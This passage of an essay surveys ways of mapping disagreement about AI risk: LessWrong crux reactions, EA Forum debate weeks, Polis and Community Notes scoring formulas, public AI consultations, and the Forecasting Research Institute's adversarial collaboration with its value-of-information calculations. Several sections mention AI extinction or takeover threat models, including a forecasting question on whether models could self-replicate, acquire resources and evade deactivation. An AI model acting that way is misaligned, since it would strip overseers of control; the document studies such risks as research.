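In 2023 LessWrong added reactions, small labeled icons that show who used them. Readers can react to a whole comment or to a few selected words, which largely addresses the complaint that one vote can't cover several claims. The labels are more specific than agreement. They include "Crux", for a statement whose truth or falsity would change the reader's other beliefs, "Not a crux", for one that wouldn't, and a label for readers who have changed their minds.

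This is the only feature on either forum designed specifically for marking cruxes. Suppose someone posts the hypothetical proof that no AI system could disable a certain off switch. The economist agrees with it and the engineer doubts it slightly, so agreement votes would make the proof look like the center of their dispute. If both mark it "Not a crux" and both mark a later sentence about whether companies would halt after a warning sign as a crux, readers can see that the dispute doesn't depend on the proof. This takes a few seconds, but both have to know what "crux" means and be willing to mark cruxes under their own names. People might use an anonymous version more, and one user has suggested anonymous votes on selected passages.

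A reaction also can't show how much a person would change their view, or in which direction. Two people who both mark the sentence about halting may agree on whether it's true, in which case it isn't a double crux.

### Debate weeks

During debate weeks, the EA Forum also asks users to take a position on a single statement, shown above a slider in a banner on the front page. Each user, whatever their karma, has one icon to place anywhere between full disagreement and full agreement, and can attach a comment. Users can move their icons later, so the site records changes of view.

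The first event was a week in July 2024 on whether AI welfare, the idea that AI systems may have interests that deserve protection, should be a priority for effective altruists. The organizers had hoped for 50 participants and got 558 voters and 28 posts. They had wanted the equivalent of 25 people to move by a quarter of the slider, and 53 people, almost one voter in ten, moved at least that far, which is a lot for a week of online argument. But some of them may have been reacting to the wording, because the organizers defined "priority" as at least 5% of the movement's unrestricted talent and money, and several users complained about the framing. Only 30 users named a post that had changed their mind, and the second most influential post was the announcement of the event itself, so the organizers couldn't tell which arguments had worked.

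In October 2024, a debate on animal welfare and global health attracted 564 votes. The debate wasn't about AI, but it shows how people who explain their votes compare with voters overall. The 146 who left a comment had an average position of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for all voters, so on that question, at least, the commenters were a fair sample of the voters.

*Existential Choices Debate Week*, in March 2025, came closer to AI risk. Users marked on a slider how far they agreed with the statement that, at the margin, reducing the chance of human extinction is better than improving the futures in which people survive. Invited philosophers and researchers, including Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, answered users' questions. A user's position on the slider is, by itself, little evidence of their view of the danger, because people who think extinction is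 very unlikely could disagree with the statement, and so could people who think it can't be prevented.

A few weeks later the Forum let all authors insert polls in their own posts, and launched the feature with *DIY Debate Week* (2025). Howard's question about the power of high-karma voters was one of the resulting polls.

The most recent AI-related debate week, in March 2026, was on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Users had voted on the topic, but the organizer, Toby Tremlett, chose the entry that came third. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) referred those who wondered why to an earlier caveat about legal and practical constraints. The week produced 18 posts, according to *Best of*, the organizer's selection of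 highlights.

Before voting began, a commenter objected to the slider's statement. The version in *Announcing*, the post that opened preparations, said AGI would "probably" go well for animals and defined "probably" as a 70% chance. The commenter argued that someone who put the chance at 60% should answer no and someone who put it at 80% should answer yes, so a sliding scale had nothing to measure. He proposed letting people give the probability itself. The organizer deleted "probably" instead, because that required no programming.

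Voters' explanations, collected in Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, show how much their positions left out. One voter placed himself at 0% agreement but explained that he didn't expect things to go badly for animals either, since he thought nobody could know. Another, who had estimated a 70% chance and still had the deleted definition in mind, wondered whether he should therefore vote in the exact middle. Peter Wildeford voted near the middle because he saw two questions in the statement: whether the things that make AGI go well for humans would also help animals, and what usually happens to animals in worlds where humans do well.

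Yet the comments also give reasons that scores alone would not show. Tremlett's own answer depended on what kind of AGI to expect, since he thought a modest gain in productivity would lead to a different result from an uncontrollable machine. Two voters traced part of their disagreement to whether most animals in the future will be farmed or wild. Another wrote that he had first agreed slightly, expecting AGI to speed up cultured meat, but moved to slight disagreement after considering that two centuries of technology had been good for people and terrible for farmed animals. One user read the final chart as showing votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a slight majority disagreeing.

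Tremlett encouraged people to find the cruxes themselves by highlighting a phrase in someone's comment and inserting a poll on it. If enough people voted on these sub-questions in a thread about AI risk, the polls would come close to providing the conditional claims that Arbital lacked. None of the four debate weeks up to March 2026 was about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, although users have suggested topics such as whether the movement gives too little weight to longer AI timelines, and whether policy work on AI safety currently does more good than technical work.

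## Polis: finding statements that opposed groups share

Participants on Polis, an open-source website, write statements and vote on dozens of them, whereas everyone in an EA Forum debate week votes on one statement written by the organizers. The software groups people who vote alike, then ranks the statements by how much support they get in every group. Development of Polis began in 2012, and governments, journalists and activists have since used it for questions about Uber, online alcohol sales and AI.

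### How a conversation works

An organizer posts an open question, such as "What problems are you facing?", and usually adds some seed statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what happens next:

1. Each participant sees one statement at a time, in a partly random order, and votes agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can submit a new statement, ideally a short one that makes a single point, and moderators can reject or remove it.
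2. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote, and it leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.
3. A standard statistical method, principal components analysis, finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most. This gives each person a position on a flat map, with people who vote alike close together.
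4. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and most distinct from each other.

Polis users cannot reply to a statement. The designers left out threads because threads let individuals pull a conversation off topic. Someone who objects can vote against the statement or submit another one, which everybody can then vote on.

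The best-known case is a 2015 discussion in Taiwan about whether and how Uber should operate there. Close to 2,000 people took part. After moderators removed unclear and repetitive statements and the software dropped people who had cast few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against it. Both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport in general.

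In the Uber discussion, the map's two dimensions accounted for 22% and 6% of the variation in votes, so the map leaves out more than two thirds of it. Two people in the same group can still disagree about many statements.

### Scoring agreement across groups

To rank statements by shared support, Polis first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

(1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

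Adding 1 to a group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes keeps a handful of early votes from counting for too much. A group with no votes gets 50%, and a group in which both of two voters agree gets 75% instead of 100%. The software then multiplies the results for all the groups together.

Suppose 50 people who worry about AI risk and 50 skeptics vote on three statements:

| Invented statement | Worried group agrees | Skeptical group agrees | Total | Score |
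| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction this century | 50 | 10 | 60 | 51/52 × 11/52 ≈ 0.21 |
| AI companies should have to report dangerous capabilities | 30 | 30 | 60 | 31/52 × 31/52 ≈ 0.36 |
| Governments should fund more research on AI safety | 45 | 20 | 65 | 46/52 × 21/52 ≈ 0.36 |

A site that ranked statements by total approval would rank the first two equally, but Polis ranks the second well above the first because both groups tend to agree with it.

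A weakness of the formula is that strong support in one group can make up for weak support in the other. The third statement therefore scores very slightly higher than the second, although most skeptics don't agree with it. Stray's practical recipe for neutrality, which uses the approval of the least satisfied side, would rank the second far above the third. A Polis ranking is good for finding candidates for common ground, but readers should check the percentages for each group before calling a statement shared.

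The score also shrinks as the number of groups grows. If 80% of every group agrees, the score is about 0.64 with two groups and about 0.33 with five. Scores can therefore rank statements within one conversation but not between conversations. Since every group counts equally, a group of eight can lower a statement's score as much as a group of 800 can. This protects minorities, but it makes the result depend on how the algorithm divides participants into groups.

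### The bridging formula on X

Bridging means ranking content by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. X, formerly Twitter, uses it to decide which Community Notes to display. Volunteers write these notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X says it shows a note publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

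Community Notes builds on Polis's method, according to Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*. But it doesn't sort people into groups. It places every rater and every note on a continuous scale of viewpoints. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the feature's original name), predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as a sum of four terms:

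predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all of these from the ratings alone. The third term is the note's score. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if its score was at least 0.40.

In an example with an overall average of 0.2, two raters of ordinary leniency have viewpoints of −0.8 and +0.8. A one-sided note has a viewpoint of +0.6 and a helpfulness of 0.1. The formula predicts a rating of −0.18 from the first rater, who dislikes the note, and 0.78 from the second, who likes it. Viewpoint explains the second rater's approval, so the note's helpfulness stays at 0.1 and X doesn't display it. A note with a viewpoint of zero and a helpfulness of 0.5 gets a prediction of 0.7 for both raters, and X displays it. When the software fits the formula to the data, it penalizes large helpfulness scores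 five times as heavily as strong viewpoints, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where it can.

The Twitter team tested the formula on users who weren't contributors. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of formula were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority of raters. The team used that survey to pick its algorithm, so 41% is probably an overestimate. In a second survey in April 2022, with new notes, the reduction was 26%, though that survey also included notes that scored too low for display. On Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

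Outside researchers have found larger effects on how far a post spreads. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by the team that runs Community Notes, cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another that found an average reduction in spread of 62%. But a note can only affect a post's spread after the note appears, and a 2025 public comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that notes appear slowly.

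Organized groups can also interfere. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. X had been displaying the note, but it lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The formula makes such campaigns harder because votes from people with one viewpoint count for little, but it can't rule them out.

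### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose Community Notes, but volunteers' ratings still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended this arrangement a few months earlier. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one.

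The AI writer finds posts that users have flagged, researches them and drafts several notes. Models trained on past ratings then predict which drafts volunteers will find helpful. After submitting a note, the system deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but it also means that X has tuned the writer to win approval. When raters on all sides share a mistake, little in that tuning would lead the system to correct it.

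Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Both had also worked on the 2025 proposal with members of X's team. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones, a modest success for notes meant to appeal to both sides.

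Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. Their system could only write about a post once enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When they recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

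It is unclear how Community Notes has handled claims about AI risk, and the system seems suited to only some of them. Suppose someone posts that half of all AI researchers expect AI to cause human extinction. A note could point out that the median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, and both worried readers and skeptics might find that helpful. But if someone posts that AI will probably kill everyone by 2040, there is no established fact to cite against it. Miller and colleagues' writer may decline to write a note if it can't find good enough sources, and one of the models that screen its drafts favors notes without opinion.

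The scale of viewpoints is also a problem because, as Li and Bakker observe, a rater's position on it closely tracks left-right politics. Views on AI risk don't follow party lines, so a note could win over both left-wing and right-wing skeptics and still strike worried readers as unfair. Polis avoids this problem by calculating its map from votes in a single conversation, so in a discussion of AI risk the main division would probably concern AI.

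### What people have agreed on about AI

Several organizations have used Polis or a similar tool to ask people about AI. None set out to ask how likely a catastrophe is, but some of the statements in their exercises are closely related to that question.

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot by the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the research organization AI Objectives Institute. OpenAI funded it as one of ten experiments in public input. The team first asked an international group of 528 members to set priorities for governing AI. Of the 389 statements, 307 had the agreement of at least 70% of voters, and 171 had the agreement of at least 90%.

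On AI risk, participants broadly agreed that countries were already in an AI arms race and that somebody should prevent it. They rejected proposals for a global AI agency or for placing all AI development in one company or state, ideas that came mostly from people thinking about artificial general intelligence. They did support a permanent international forum on regulating AI.

The 70% figure is only a majority of whoever voted, which can make the consensus look stronger than it is. Devine and colleagues say the question was so broad that the voting didn't separate people clearly, so the result is weak evidence of agreement between opponents. The participants also weren't a cross-section of the public. About half worked in or around AI, about half were in the United Kingdom, and the team recruited partly through newsletters, including one for effective altruists in London.

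Agreement was much harder to find on a narrower question, whether AI should change its answers on subjects like women's rights to suit local laws and culture. Among 327 young people from various countries, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement, compared with 43 of 75 among 212 participants in Taiwan. Devine and colleagues conclude that public consensus about AI may break down when people face specific decisions. That is plausible, but the team chose the second question because it was contentious and put it to different people, so the difference may have other causes.

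The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, ran a larger exercise with a single sample for OpenAI, described in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). In it, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, voted on statements about what it would take to make AI safe, and could add their own. The exercise used a site called AllOurIdeas rather than Polis. Each person saw two statements at a time and picked the more important one, and the site ranked statements by how often they were picked.

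The organizers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and the participants wrote 44, but the five highest-ranked statements all came from participants. The top statement was a worry about relying too much on something people don't understand, and the second was a call for sufficient regulation. The organizers then sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance had the highest average scores. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth, behind two other specific risks, misuse and poor performance.

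Paired comparisons show what people would put first, which Polis doesn't record. But one ranking for the whole sample can't show whether AI takeover was everyone's sixth concern or first for some people and last for others. The organizers also removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one saying that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This was reasonable for an exercise meant to guide OpenAI's safety tests, but it meant participants couldn't vote on one of the strongest possible positions.

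The Collective Intelligence Project also worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Devine and colleagues cite the project as further evidence that people agree on broad questions about AI.

The most recent example is much smaller. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) summarizes a Polis exercise at Rhodes House in Oxford with 61 participants, 20 statements and 551 votes, or about nine votes per person. Polis sorted participants into three opinion groups of 17, 21 and 8 people and left the other 15 ungrouped. Fourteen statements had broad support, and six divided the groups.

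### Are shared statements bland?

One complaint about such lists is that a statement everyone accepts is usually one that nobody would bother to deny. The Oxford results partly support this. The most popular statement, with 97% agreement, was that people should always be able to reach a real person when they use a government service, and 93% agreed that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them. In *Recursive Public*, 77 people agreed and 3 disagreed that the public needs education about the benefits and limits of generative AI.

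Some of the shared statements are more demanding. In Oxford, 87% agreed that AI companies should have to pay artists and writers for using their work in training, which would be expensive for the companies. A smaller majority, 74%, wanted a British body with the power to shut down harmful AI systems. That would require a new law, and it bears on the last step in the checkpoints objection, whether people could turn off a dangerous system. But people may disagree about what counts as "harmful". Someone who fears a takeover and someone who fears biased welfare decisions can both vote for such a body and then disagree about which systems it should shut down.

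Vague wording also makes it easy to agree with statements that seem to conflict. In *Recursive Public*, 42 people agreed and 4 disagreed that there should be less discussion of how to "moralise AI". Participants also reached consensus that regulation should reflect a range of moral traditions. Different people may have voted on the two statements, or voters may have understood "moralise" in different ways, but there is no way to find out because Polis doesn't allow replies.

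The scoring formula probably encourages bland statements. A mild proposal that 90% find acceptable scores higher than a bold one that half of each group loves and the other half hates. Polis doesn't record how much a statement matters to each voter, although its designers said in 2021 that they planned to add this.

A dull statement can be useful when people wrongly assume that their opponents reject it. The 2023 paper by Small and colleagues describes a discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky, a town of about 65,000 people that national politics had deeply divided. About 2,000 residents took part and found that they agreed about traffic, internet access and holding officials accountable. Liability insurance for Uber drivers is also a dull subject, but a government can require it. On AI risk, a proposal that companies must report dangerous capabilities could be useful in the same way, since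 people can support it without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

### Divisive statements and cruxes

Polis also lists the statements that best distinguish each group from everyone else. For each statement, it divides the group's estimated probability of agreeing by that of all other participants. In the invented example, the worried group's probability of agreeing that AI could cause extinction is 0.98 and the skeptics' is 0.21, so the worried group is about 4.6 times as likely to agree. Polis also accounts for the number of votes, so that a difference based on three votes doesn't reach the top of the list.

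The divisive statements from Oxford are much more interesting than the shared ones:

| Statement, paraphrased | All | Group A (17) | Group B (21) | Group C (8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow AI down until its effects on people are clearer | 64% | 31% | 79% | 100% |
| Offer families facing serious illness AI tools, even imperfect ones | 49% | 15% | 94% | 0% |
| Let companies replace workers with AI only if they help them find new roles | 43% | 6% | 67% | 86% |
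| AI company is better than none for a lonely elderly person | 67% | 79% | 40% | 83% |

In the second row, the group most comfortable with AI mostly did not support giving families imperfect tools, while a group that wanted to slow AI down strongly supported it. Group C, the most cautious of the three, was the most likely to approve of AI companions for elderly people. Bristow and colleagues' warning about reducing opinions on AI to two camps applies here. But the groups are very small. A figure of 86% in a group of eight probably means that six out of seven people agreed, so one changed vote would move it by 14 percentage points.

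Opposed groups disagree about these statements, but a statement is a crux only if settling it could change somebody's conclusion, and Polis doesn't measure that. In the Uber discussion, the company's opponents tended to disagree that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi service could improve. Settling the question of manners would probably not have changed anybody's view of Uber. The groups also disagreed about whether Uber's drivers drove more safely. That question is more likely to be a crux because both groups considered safety a top priority.

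The statement about slowing AI down has a different problem, because it is mostly a conclusion and the votes don't show people's reasons. Members of group A may have rejected it because they think AI already does more good than harm, because they expect other countries to carry on, or because they think people learn about a technology by using it. Evidence that other countries would also slow down might persuade voters with the second reason but not the others. On a forum somebody would ask them why, and Kialo would list the reasons under the statement.

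Participants can partly get around this by submitting their reasons as separate statements. Someone could submit "I would support slowing down if every country did", and if many people in group A agreed, the organizers would learn what the disagreement depends on. The invented engineer could submit "If the leading AI companies would halt after a clear warning sign, I would worry much less about extinction". If most worried participants agreed while most skeptics already expected the companies to halt, the organizers would have found something very close to a crux without asking anyone for a probability. But Polis doesn't prompt participants to write such statements, and people don't always know what would change their minds.

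Researchers could also check which votes best predict a vote on the main question. The table of votes already exists, so this would be quick, but it could easily mislead. If people who worry about extinction also tend to oppose new data centers, a vote on data centers will help predict their view of extinction even if neither opinion depends on the other.

The organizers in Taiwan usually follow the online vote with a meeting. In *Recursive Public*, around 40 people met there in person to discuss whether AI should adapt its answers to local culture. Most agreed that users should be able to switch the output themselves. Participants still disagreed strongly about whether models should adapt their answers in the first place, but at the meeting they could ask each other for reasons.

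## The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to spend eight weeks working out why. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views jointly design questions or tests that could settle their dispute. The participants gave probabilities for every crux that reached the forecasting stage, including the conditional probabilities that Arbital never collected, so researchers can calculate how much each crux mattered to them. Polis, by contrast, shows organizers where opinion divides but leaves the reasons for a later meeting, and it can't record how much an answer would change anyone's mind.

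### The tournament of 2022

FRI had already tried persuasion on a larger scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the tournament had four stages and rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

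After four months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the discussion hadn't materially changed either group's forecasts.

Readers offered several explanations for the results. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Another commenter saw no one among the experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning, and a third noticed that team discussion had dwindled. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test these complaints.

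### Eight weeks of organized argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two groups of participants. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for it. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the specialists among them.

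All 22 participants forecast whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers called the ultimate question. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not necessarily count.

The work went as follows:

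1. Participants gave a first forecast and wrote out their reasons.
2. They argued on a private online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in when an exchange turned combative.
3. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. Each summarized the other's view, and then the two looked for cruxes, much as in a double crux conversation. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.
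4. The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or would not happen by 2030. Staff turned the most promising 33 into precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each.
5. Four questions then got about an hour of work from each participant. One of them, on economic growth, ran to 2070.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Skeptics also had a reading list on the case for concern about AI risk and three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no equivalent list of skeptical reading for the concerned group. If anything, then, the design gave skeptics more reason to change their views.

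The two groups' forecasts of AI risk hardly changed during the project. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited events outside the project, namely the release of GPT-4 and the fact that politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. Only one of the six cited a reason that sounds like a skeptic's argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

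Failure to understand the other side doesn't seem to explain this. In a final survey, participants listed the best three arguments for each camp, and the two camps' lists matched well. Concerned participants wrote that the skeptics' best arguments included the difficulty of killing everyone and the many steps that would have to go wrong for extinction to happen. Skeptics wrote that the best arguments for concern included that alignment is an unsolved technical problem and that competition makes developers careless. However, the researchers judged the match themselves, and people can list an argument without appreciating its strength. Some participants also complained that the other camp misunderstood them. Still, Field's suggestion that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity can't be the main explanation for these 11 skeptics' views.

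Adversarial collaborations between scientists don't reliably change minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run an experiment together, while FRI's participants could only agree on what to look for and wait until 2030.

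### The value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by value of information (VOI), which measures how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change a person's belief. Each participant estimates how likely the catastrophe is, P(U); how likely the candidate crux is to turn out "yes", P(C); and how likely the catastrophe is if it does, P(U|C). These three probabilities determine the probability of the catastrophe if the answer is "no".

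In the report's example, a concerned participant at 25% gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true and would drop to 6.2% if it did. The other 80% of the time she must end up at

(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 = 29.7%

because the two possible future beliefs, weighted by their chances, have to average out to her belief today. The next step is to measure how far each of these is from 25%. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

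KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, the drop to 6.2% scores 0.054 and the rise to 29.7% scores 0.0025. The VOI is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. This figure is meaningful mainly in comparison with the VOI of the best possible question, asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone at 25%, the oracle's answer has a VOI of 0.244, so this crux has about 5% of the maximum VOI.

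That example was typical of the concerned group, whose median member's most valuable question on the whole list was worth 5.3% as much as the oracle's answer. For the median skeptic, the figure was 9.5%. A question would be worth that much to a skeptic at 1% if the answer would move them to either 3.37% or 0.41%.

A question about an alarming event has no value of information for a forecaster if the answer would not change their estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's replication page for its adversarial collaboration describes a skeptic, under the alias Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate of catastrophe would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

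An event can also greatly change someone's forecast even if they consider it very unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave this only a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. People often call them cruxes in ordinary argument, but the distinction matters when choosing what to investigate now.

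### The value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person, and a question that moves two people equally far in the same direction may leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far learning the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs. It starts from the gap today, taking the KL divergence in both directions and adding the two. From this it subtracts the average gap after the answer is known:

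VOD = gap now − [P(C) × gap if yes + P(not C) × gap if no]

A positive result means the two should end up closer. Because they usually disagree about P(C) as well, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds.

For the invented engineer and economist, whether the leading companies would halt after a clear warning sign is a very good crux. Their estimates, now 20% and 1%, would fall to 3% and 0.3% if they learned that the companies would halt, and rise to 31% and 15% if they learned the opposite. Combining their odds gives a 78% chance that the companies would halt, and the VOD is more than 85% of the present gap. No question from the real project had a comparable effect for the typical pair.

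Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For the median pair, the best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can replicate on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. One of the two versions of this question was the most useful on the list for 49 pairs, and the next-best question was the most useful for seven.

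The researchers use Blake, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%, to illustrate how a question can reduce disagreement. If the evaluators find these abilities, Blake's estimate rises to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, so the gap grows from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points. If they don't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4%, Blake's barely changes, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Blake gives a 15% chance that the evaluators will find the abilities and Yael gives 31.5%, which combine to 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability, the question is expected to remove 5.35% of their disagreement.

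(Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a gap of 21.48 points, which is what one gets by taking 5.35% off 22.7. But the 5.35% is a share of the KL measure. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points.)

Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned camp becoming less worried if nothing alarming happens. A confident skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would soon be above 1%, her estimate today would have to be higher than 0.1%. So by her own estimate, a search for cruxes that would bring her halfway to the other side will nearly always fail.

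### Whose evidence counts

The cruxes that mattered most to one camp mostly mattered little to the other. The table gives median answers for six questions, all of which resolve by 2030. "Risk" is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
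| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers declare war and stay at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
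| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each camp's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would become far less worried if alignment researchers did, but the median skeptic wouldn't react at all. "They seem to think very differently to me", one skeptic said. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, which seems right. This means an objection will carry different weight depending on whose name is attached to it.

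The alignment researchers' opinions would also widen the gap between the camps more than anything else on the 2030 list. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both think the researchers probably won't become less worried, so they should expect to end up about three percentage points further apart. A question can therefore be a crux for one person, and very informative, without helping to resolve the dispute.

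Several topics that people often argue about online had no informational value for the median participant in either camp. These included faster economic growth, a partisan split over AI, a government requirement to test models before release, and published examples of models showing instrumental convergence. One participant thought such examples were too easy to produce to be informative, and another said the result would depend entirely on who was judging. The idea of instrumental convergence mattered a good deal to both camps, as the METR question shows, so the problem was probably the question's wording.

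Even the METR question has this problem. One skeptic noted that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely". Evading deactivation could mean starting spare copies on rented servers or, much harder, breaking into guarded data centers. Concerned participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others would be reassured that the tests had detected it in time. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%.

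It is unclear how far to trust these numbers. Forecasters have been tested mostly on events up to two years away, and little is known about how well anyone makes conditional forecasts. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing growing numbers of people, their median forecast after a "yes" was 37%. After an hour's work on a version of the question, the median was 17%. A "yes" had gone from raising their forecast to lowering it, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

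People may also misjudge what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected their forecasts to change little if governments adopted particular AI policies, yet some lowered their forecasts that spring because politicians were paying attention. With 11 people on each side, many of the crux rankings could be due to chance, though the concerned camp's top questions held up in the researchers' uncertainty analysis.

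### A thousand years instead of eighty

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. FRI added a survey about outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

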